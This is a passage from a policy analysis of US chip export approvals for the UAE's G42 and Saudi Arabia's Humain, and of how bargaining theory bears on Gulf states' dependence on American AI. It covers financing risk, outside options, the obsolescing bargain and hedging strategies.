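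The UAE would also give up some of what it wanted from G42, which Abu Dhabi built as a national champion that could own chips and decide how to use them. Under American majority owners with real control, G42 could keep buying chips, but it might put a higher-paying American customer ahead of an Emirati ministry.

### Building on a nine-month permission

A data centre takes longer to build than G42's approval lasts. If Khazna had started a 100-megawatt building on the day the rule took effect and built it as fast as the first two in Abu Dhabi, it would be ready in January 2028, nine months after the approval ends.

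The builder and its lenders would have to commit most of the money long before they knew whether G42 could fill the building. Based on the figures Tareq Amin gives for Humain, a 100-megawatt data centre would cost about $1.15 billion without chips. If the builder pays 8 percent interest on that amount, an empty building would cost it $92 million a year.

A lender has to allow for that possibility even if it thinks renewal is likely. In the Carnegie model of data-centre finances, a one-year delay costs an American site of this size $543 million. A one-in-five chance of that delay would reduce the project's expected value by about $109 million. The lender could charge more interest, ask the Abu Dhabi government for a guarantee or hold back part of the loan until BIS renews the approval.

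A lender could also insist that an American company own the chips. Oracle's approval doesn't expire in April 2027, so a building with Oracle's chips is safer collateral than one that depends on G42's chips. The deadline therefore gives projects a reason to use American-owned chips, whether or not Americans buy G42 itself.

G42 can reduce the risk by importing chips early. Its two finished buildings have room for roughly 100,000 GB300s, and it could try to fill them before April if Nvidia can deliver that many. This would not help with the remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE, because even Epoch AI's optimistic forecast has those buildings ready in the third quarter of 2027, after the approval ends. Epoch AI estimates that equipment for 800 megawatts would cost about $24 billion. If the chips lose their value over four years, storing them until the buildings are ready would cost around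 $500 million a month.

If the approval ended, G42 could keep running its existing machines but would again have to apply for a licence for each new purchase, as it did before July. Khazna began the Abu Dhabi campus in June 2025, before G42 had its November licence, although TNW claims that no operator can finance several gigawatts on permission it must repeatedly requalify for. A state-backed company will take risks that a bank won't, so the short approval may raise the Emirati state's share of the cost more than it slows construction.

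If G42 applies by early March, the Commerce Secretary should decide before the April deadline, because the secretary has 30 days to rule on an application. But if the secretary misses that limit, the rule doesn't automatically extend G42's approval.

### What could change before April

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, three months before G42's approval ends. Il Foglio reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July decision "corrupt" because entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Warren has demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify about the rule, and from January Democratic committee chairs can compel him to do so.

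Congress would find it hard to overturn the rule by law, because President Trump could veto the bill. The deadline means the rule's opponents could make officials reluctant to renew G42's approval, which would be easier than removing the company from the list. To renew it, Lutnick would have to approve an application or BIS would have to issue a notice while committees were investigating G42's links with the president's family. Investigations could also deter American investors, who might fear a subpoena if they bought G42's shares.

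Hearings could also help G42 if they led officials to publish clear conditions. A lender would find a demanding security agreement with a fixed five-year term easier to work with than a vague promise of friendship. But the administration would have to write down what it expects, which it has not done yet.

Saudi Arabia is still not in Group A:5, and Humain needs a licence for every shipment of advanced chips to the kingdom. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce gave Humain and G42 equal licences, but eight months later it exempted only G42 from the licence requirement.

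Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same status as the UAE, although it cites no actual request. Morgan Lewis also expects the UAE rule to become the template for the region. Israel would gain less than Saudi Arabia on chips, because it is in Group A:6, which BIS already exempts from the country-based licence requirement. It would mainly gain easier access to military and other sensitive goods.

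Saudi Arabia could point to its own defence agreement with the United States and its promise to invest almost $1 trillion there. It would have more trouble matching the UAE's record on security, because Humain works openly with Chinese AI developers and has not been through the years of outside checks that G42 has. American ownership would also be harder to arrange. PIF and Aramco own all of Humain, which the Saudi state founded in 2025 to carry out its AI plans, so the state would have to sell control of it. If Washington exempted Humain without requiring a sale, G42 could reasonably ask why it had to sell.

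The difference in status already gives the UAE an advantage in attracting American tenants. Amazon and xAI can send any number of advanced chips to their own sites in Abu Dhabi without a licence. The 150,000 chips that Amazon plans to install in Riyadh, and those for xAI's planned 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia, still need a licence from BIS.

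## What the bargain is worth if one state dominates AI

If the United States gained a lasting lead in AI, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would still own chips, data-centre sites and shares in AI companies, and they would have American promises of more. The shares might be very valuable, but the chips would age, and the United States could refuse to replace them. The Gulf states would also be in a weaker position in later negotiations, because the United States would need them less and they would have fewer alternatives.

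### What the Gulf states would still hold

One state's dominance of AI could begin quietly, with the leading country raising its prices, selling foreigners last year's models or keeping the best ones for its own companies and armed forces. The Gulf states' capital, energy and land would then provide different kinds of access, or in some cases none.

| Gulf asset | Control of chips | Use of the best models | Model weights |
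|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already delivered | Yes, while they last | No | Only published or home-grown ones |
| Buildings and power supply | Only with someone's chips inside | Only if a contract provides it | No |
| Shares in AI companies | No | No, though profits could pay for it | No |
| American promises | New chips, on conditions | Yes, on American terms | None known |

Chips give their owner real control, but only temporarily. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, points out that advanced chips are at their peak only briefly before a new generation arrives. Suppose the Gulf states had 5 percent as much computing power as the United States when deliveries stopped. If half their chips wore out over the next two years while American computing power doubled each year, they would have 0.6 percent as much as the United States.

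How much this mattered would depend on what they used the chips for. A ministry that used them to translate documents and check tax returns might not notice the gap for years, because old chips do that work as well as they did when new, but an army facing an opponent with better AI would notice much sooner.

Hosting data centers would help little if the best American models never ran in the Gulf. The leading labs keep some of their strongest models unreleased, and a data center's tenant decides which models to run there. OpenAI could run its newest model in Texas and an older one in Abu Dhabi. The public terms of the campus agreement cover megawatts, operators and security, but not which models will run there.

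Shares in American AI companies are the Gulf's best insurance against American dominance. If a company that MGX partly owns came to control the most capable AI, its profits could be enormous just as the Gulf's chips were losing their value. MGX's $20 billion paper gain on Anthropic suggests how large the payout might be. But a minority stake would bring in money without access to the models, and the money would buy that access only if the leader were willing to sell it. A hostile American government could also freeze the shares, since they would be subject to American law.

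American promises would be the least dependable part of what the Gulf states receive. Even the "ironclad" commitment to supply chips depends on American officials deciding that security conditions have been met. A dominant United States would have less to gain from Gulf investment and electricity, and so less reason to keep its promises. It might still keep them to reassure other customers, especially if those customers could turn to China.

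### How two sides might divide the gains

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) presents a way to calculate what each party should expect from a negotiation, and lists trade between two states among the situations it covers. The calculation starts from each side's outside option, which is what it would have without a deal.

Nash set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. The parties should not accept a deal if another one would make both better off. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Removing options they would have rejected should not change their choice. He proved that only the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains meets these conditions.

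If the parties can settle differences with money, and money is worth about the same to both, the answer is simple. Call the total value of cooperation S, the Gulf's outside option d(Gulf) and the leading state's outside option d(leader). If the Gulf receives x, it gains x − d(Gulf), and the leader gains S − x − d(leader). These two gains always add up to the same total, so their product is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gets its outside option plus half of what the deal adds:

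Gulf's share = d(Gulf) + (S − d(Gulf) − d(leader)) / 2

The numbers below are invented. They show only how the formula works.

| Invented case, with S = 100 | d(Gulf) | d(leader) | Added by the deal | Gulf gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Gulf's alternatives get worse | 5 | 60 | 35 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| Leader's alternatives improve | 20 | 75 | 5 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
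| Both happen | 5 | 75 | 20 | 15 | 85 |

The Gulf's outside option might fall from 20 to 5 if Chinese models and chips fell years behind American ones. The leader's might rise from 60 to 75 if American companies got power faster at home or other countries offered them better sites. Lasting American dominance could bring both changes, which together would halve the Gulf's share.

The Gulf gets 22.5 in both middle rows, but the deal is much more fragile when the leader's alternatives have improved. The deal then adds only 5, so an extra 6 in insurance or air defence costs would leave the two sides better off without it.

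A larger total would benefit the Gulf only if the leader needed the Gulf's help to produce the increase. Suppose better AI doubled S to 200, but the leader could earn 160 of that alone. If the Gulf's outside option stayed at 20, it would again get 30.

To derive the formula, Nash assumed that the parties were equally skilled, highly rational and fully informed about each other's wishes. He also assumed that neither could affect the other's well-being without its consent, which is untrue here because the United States can impose sanctions or move its forces out of the Gulf. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) derives the same even split differently, but finds that a party gets less if it is more risk-averse. A country that relies on American interceptors during a war may well be the more risk-averse party.

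Money cannot settle everything either. In one of Nash's examples, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. They use no money, and each gives up things that the other values more. G42's removal of Huawei equipment resembled this kind of barter. Both sides can gain a lot from such a swap, but they have no common unit for checking whether they gained equally.

### Who cannot leave after the building is finished

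Outside options also change once someone has spent money they cannot get back. Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) describes the best-known version of this, the "obsolescing bargain". As *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains, a mining company can choose among several countries, so a government that wants a mine has to offer generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot take it away, so the government can raise taxes, demand a share of the business or seize it outright.

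Many governments did so in the early 1970s, but companies could defend themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by moving their rigs out, cancelling investments and enlisting the US government.

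The theory worked less well for factories, especially high-technology ones, because a government that seizes a factory doesn't get the technology the company develops later. A study of carmakers in Mexico found that the government had the most power before the companies arrived, when they wanted access to its market. Later, the promise of more technology kept the government dependent on them. Vernon wrote in *Research on transnational corporations* that, after governments had nationalised many mines and oilfields, the newer foreign subsidiaries made their money largely from patents, technology and brand names.

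AI data centres in Abu Dhabi differ even more from Vernon's mines, because the host has paid for much of what cannot be moved. If OpenAI never signed its lease at Stargate UAE, it could rent elsewhere, but Khazna would own two very large buildings designed for a particular kind of tenant.

The short life of chips weakens the host further. If a building lasts 15 years and its chips last four, the owner has to replace the chips about three times. Each replacement gives the American side a new chance to change its terms or go somewhere else.

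A government that seized an oilfield in the 1970s could pump oil from it for decades, but seized AI chips would be useful for only a few years. If the UAE seized a gigawatt of American-owned chips two years after installation, it would gain about $15 billion of equipment, assuming the chips had cost $30 billion and kept half their value. Two years later it would need new chips, which the United States would presumably refuse to sell. The buildings alone, without chips, would have cost $11 billion to $12 billion. Emirati assets in the United States would also be exposed to retaliation.

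Chip replacement reverses Vernon's bargain as long as one country controls the supply of good replacements. If Huawei could fill the same data halls with comparable chips, the UAE could wait for the American chips to age and then invite offers from both sides. The host also keeps some of the power that Vernon described, because nobody can move a power station. A tenant without spare capacity elsewhere would rather pay higher rent for a year or two than switch off its service.

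*The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) reports that Vernon, in his last book, imagined host governments asking an established investor, "What have you done for me lately?" In the Gulf, the United States can ask the host the same question, as it has asked G42 for one concession after another.

### Dependence and networks

Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether a country can turn another's economic dependence into political power. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined Nazi Germany's trade with Eastern Europe, Albert Hirschman argued that it can. If a small country gains much from trade with a large one and cannot easily find another partner, the large one can threaten to stop trading. Hirschman thought this power could arise from ordinary trade, without anyone planning it.

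The exchange between the United States and the Gulf is lopsided in this way. A five-gigawatt campus would hold nearly all of the UAE's advanced computing, but less than 5 percent of the capacity expected worldwide by 2030. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, applied Hirschman's argument to President Trump's use of America's large market and lead in high technology. He also described Hirschman's "supply effect", in which a country uses trade to stockpile what it needs and relies on dependable partners. For the Gulf, this would mean importing as many chips as possible while the United States allows it, although chips lose their value much faster than oil or grain.

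In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, Wagner (1988) objected that dependence alone does not produce influence. The stronger country can already use its strength to get better economic terms. If it also wants a political concession, it must offer something in return, and the exchange must leave both countries better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone.

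In the invented example, the Gulf starts with 30. Suppose Washington then asks it to cancel a Chinese project worth 4 to the Gulf. The Gulf should agree only if it gets at least 4 in return, perhaps through a smaller investment requirement. Washington should offer this only if it values the cancellation at more than 4. Wagner adds that once a large state has set its tariffs to get the most out of its trade, it cannot also use that trade for political influence.

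Wagner's reasoning may help explain why the Trump administration pressed the UAE to match chip imports with American investment, while the July 2026 rule brought no visible new concessions on China. He argued that the more a country demands economically, the less it can demand politically. But he assumed that both countries had complete information and were equally patient. He acknowledged that the country with less need of a deal might be the more impatient one, and that could be true of an American company racing its rivals for electricity.

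*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at the whole network instead of trade between two countries. Networks of money, goods and information tend to develop hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about the traffic passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

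The government needs institutions that can give such orders as well as the legal authority to do so. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could watch and block the messages that banks use to arrange payments when they agreed to do so. On the internet, the United States could collect information from the central companies but had no institutions for cutting other countries off.

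The United States' position in AI now looks more like its position in bank messaging. Nvidia, the cloud companies and several leading labs are hubs under American jurisdiction. BIS can block chip shipments, and G42's planned monitoring system would let Washington see how G42 uses the chips it already has. Washington had less control over chips rented over a network, much as with the internet, until the November 2026 rule on remote access began to close that gap.

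Farrell and Newman wrote partly in reply to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected dependence to become more even as other hubs developed and gaps in the network filled. In AI, the obvious second hub would be China. If China could export good chips in large numbers, the United States would lose much of its power to cut the Gulf off. But if one state dominated AI, then by definition no second hub would be good enough.

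### Client, power broker or lucky buyer

Analysts agree on many of the facts of the Gulf deals but not on who has come out ahead. TNW most clearly describes the Gulf as a dependent client. In its view, each concession G42 made to Washington won it another temporary permission, and even a company that has proved itself trustworthy faces "a renewal date".

Saudi Arabia has a similar problem. The Washington Institute says that Humain is diversifying its partners and trying to build systems it can eventually own, but most of those partners are American, so the leverage the kingdom hopes to gain "still runs through the United States". Phenomenal World (2026) adds that earlier technology deals transferred little technology to the Gulf and left local firms far from the frontier.

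However, the UAE has received more with each round, from the use of Microsoft's chips to imports without a licence. G42's staff are also gaining experience of running large clusters, which Washington can't take back. A dependent country can still be much better off than one with no access. The client view is most convincing as a forecast of a world in which America dominates AI, because the UAE would need American consent to keep making these gains.

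Other writers think the Gulf is acquiring lasting influence. Zalayat (2026), of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, writes that the Gulf depends on American chips, but that the United States and China increasingly need electricity, which the Gulf can supply. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* says Gulf leaders see AI as a way to increase their power in everything from defence to finance. At a Carnegie event in May 2026, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress said that Gulf states were trying to make themselves indispensable, according to Bhakta (2026). CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes* says the dependence is mutual because American firms rely on Gulf energy, capital and sites.

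The best evidence for this view is the July 2026 rule, which followed Sheikh Tahnoon's reported approach to the White House. Just Security, which opposed the change, expects it to increase Emirati influence over American AI policy. Alexander (2026) had finished an optimistic assessment of the region shortly before the fighting began, and still thought in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* that the Gulf had kept its advantages.

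But influence over an export rule is different from influence over the country that leads in AI. American companies want Gulf resources mainly because they are short of power and money now. If their lead lasted, they would probably have more of both. *America holds the chips. The UAE intends to run the region’s AI anyway*, by an Emirati writer in the Washington Examiner, is also cautious. It argues that the UAE should produce computing power and rent it to the whole region, but calls this the country's most ambitious bet and the one "most likely to fail".

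A third group of analysts worries that the United States is getting too little in return for access to its AI. Just Security objects to the July rule because it thinks control over computing power may become one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets in the coming years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) made a related argument in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, published shortly before the campus deal. They began with Russia's sale of Alaska for $7.2 million in 1867, decades before geologists found oil there. They wrote that the United States had freed itself from dependence on the Gulf's oil and should not become dependent on the region again for AI.

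Defenders of the exports reply that the United States has little power over countries that do not use its technology. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the country that leads in deploying computing power worldwide will greatly influence the rules for its use. Soliman expects the deals to keep the Gulf's growing capacity tied to American technology. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) suggests making each year's chip imports depend on the UAE's compliance, with location trackers and reports on earlier shipments. War on the Rocks also describes data centres as a tool of American power, but calls the leverage "fragile" unless Washington can enforce the conditions.

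The defenders are right that Washington's threat to withhold something works only if the buyer has come to rely on it. But their argument supports selling chips in instalments, and the July exemption gave up much of Washington's control over the timing of sales until April 2027. The United States would seem to have received especially little in return if G42 used those months to buy enough chips to train its own frontier model. That seems unlikely so far, because the finished buildings are small by frontier standards and Just Security finds that most new Gulf deals apply existing technology. G42's work with the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools is one example.

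Washington probably has more power over the Gulf than critics of cheap sales think, because the chips age and the exemption expires. But defenders of the sales overstate its immediate control, since it would have to either wait for the existing chips to age or order American companies to stop serving customers.

### Hedges against dependence

The Gulf states can protect themselves by improving their outside options. In Nash's formula, a hedge that raises d(Gulf) by 10 adds 5 to the Gulf's share if the deal goes ahead and is worth 10 if the deal collapses. If the hedge costs 4, it is therefore worth buying in either case, but if it costs 8, it is worth buying only when the chance of a collapse is above 60 percent.

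By the same logic, G42 weakened its later bargaining position when it broke with Chinese suppliers. If its Chinese equipment and contacts had added 4 to its outside option, losing them would have reduced its payoff by 2 in every later round. The break may still have been a good decision, since without it there might have been no later rounds.

Europe offers a partial alternative. MGX has increased its commitment to the French campus it is planning with Mistral, and Aramco has invested in the French quantum-computing company Pasqal. Just Security interprets both as signs that Gulf investors want options outside the American and Chinese systems. If OpenAI closed its customers' accounts in Abu Dhabi, Mistral could supply a working model and perhaps its weights, but not advanced chips. The French campus itself needs the kind of hardware that Washington controls. Mistral also has priority access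 to the computing power there, so MGX's investment would help the Gulf mainly if it led to a contract for models.

Home-grown models are the only hedge that gives the Gulf states weights they fully control. Humain's Allam needed only about 4,000 chips, so a country could maintain a similar model on hardware it already had. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that models trained on American or Chinese data carry cultural assumptions that can misrepresent local institutions, which matters for schools and public services. An Arabic model that understands Saudi family law would therefore be useful even if it were years behind in mathematics, but it would do little to protect the kingdom from a rival with far better AI for research or war.

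Chinese technology could be the strongest hedge, but it is also the one Washington watches most closely. Humain can use it more freely than G42 can. Chinese help has become less certain, however, because Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 cover the overseas deployment of restricted models, although they exempt technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Published weights would remain on Saudi servers whatever Beijing or Washington decided, but new versions might not arrive.

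Saudi Arabia's Chinese partnerships would be worth much more if China became the dominant power. The UAE would be in a worse position, with large stakes in American companies and a national champion under American ownership or supervision. Neither country can easily protect itself against both outcomes, since favoring one power tends to annoy the other.

The easiest hedge might be for the Gulf states to negotiate together. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have at times coordinated through OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, but are building AI infrastructure in competition with each other. If the leading state needs only one host, an offer from one gives it a better alternative when it bargains with the other. In the invented starting case, the leader could use a deal worth 70 from Riyadh to push Abu Dhabi's share down from 30 to 25. Riyadh could then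 offer better terms, and the bidding could go on until neither host got much more than 20.

The Middle East Institute's *Crude Compute* recommends that countries build their own networks quickly and connect them across the region later. This would avoid years of waiting for a common plan. But by the time the networks joined, each government would already have signed its own terms with American suppliers. The UAE would also have little reason to share the advantage of its better export status.

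### Who else could make this bargain?

Soliman calls the Gulf deals a "plug-and-play" framework that East Africa and South Asia could adopt. Most countries there could adopt only the security rules, such as accepting American inspectors and excluding Chinese customers. They could not finance data centres in two countries at once.

A site the size of Stargate UAE's first two buildings, plus the matching investment in the United States, would cost about $15.2 billion, more than a tenth of Kenya's annual economic output. A poor country could let an American company pay for the site and own the chips, but it would then have little to offer besides land. It would also need hundreds of megawatts of reliable electricity beyond what its homes and factories use.

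The formula shows why such a country would get so little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a deal the leader has 60 and the poor country has 1, and that with a deal they have 62 between them. The deal adds only 1, of which the poor country gets half, so it ends up with 1.5. Good behaviour does not change this unless the leader values the behaviour itself.

Qatar comes closest to the Emirati model, with gas, a large sovereign fund, a data-centre venture with Brookfield and a national AI company called Qai. But Iranian missiles can reach it too, and it is entering the market late, when two neighbours already have sites to offer. Kuwait also has a large sovereign fund, which has invested heavily in digital infrastructure abroad, but Just Security reports that AI ventures at home have struggled. Hussain notes that the UAE has the Gulf's only export-control system for goods with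 both civilian and military uses. Without one, a country would find it harder to convince BIS that it could stop chips from leaking to China.

Some rich countries could offer what the Gulf states offer but don't need to. Norway, for example, has a huge state fund and plenty of hydropower, but even the Biden administration's tiered rules left it almost unrestricted. The governments most likely to accept terms like the Gulf's are therefore those that have money and energy but that Washington does not fully trust, and there are few of them. Each new government that made such a deal would give American companies another place to build, which would weaken the bargaining position of existing hosts.

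Countries without capital or spare electricity could still offer minerals, a large market or diplomatic support. They could also pool their purchases, or run models with published weights on modest hardware. Hussain recommends that Washington use the Emirati project to benefit developing economies, and the UAE hopes to rent computing power to them. An African ministry that rented this computing power would avoid the cost of building its own data centre, but its access would depend on both Abu Dhabi and Washington.
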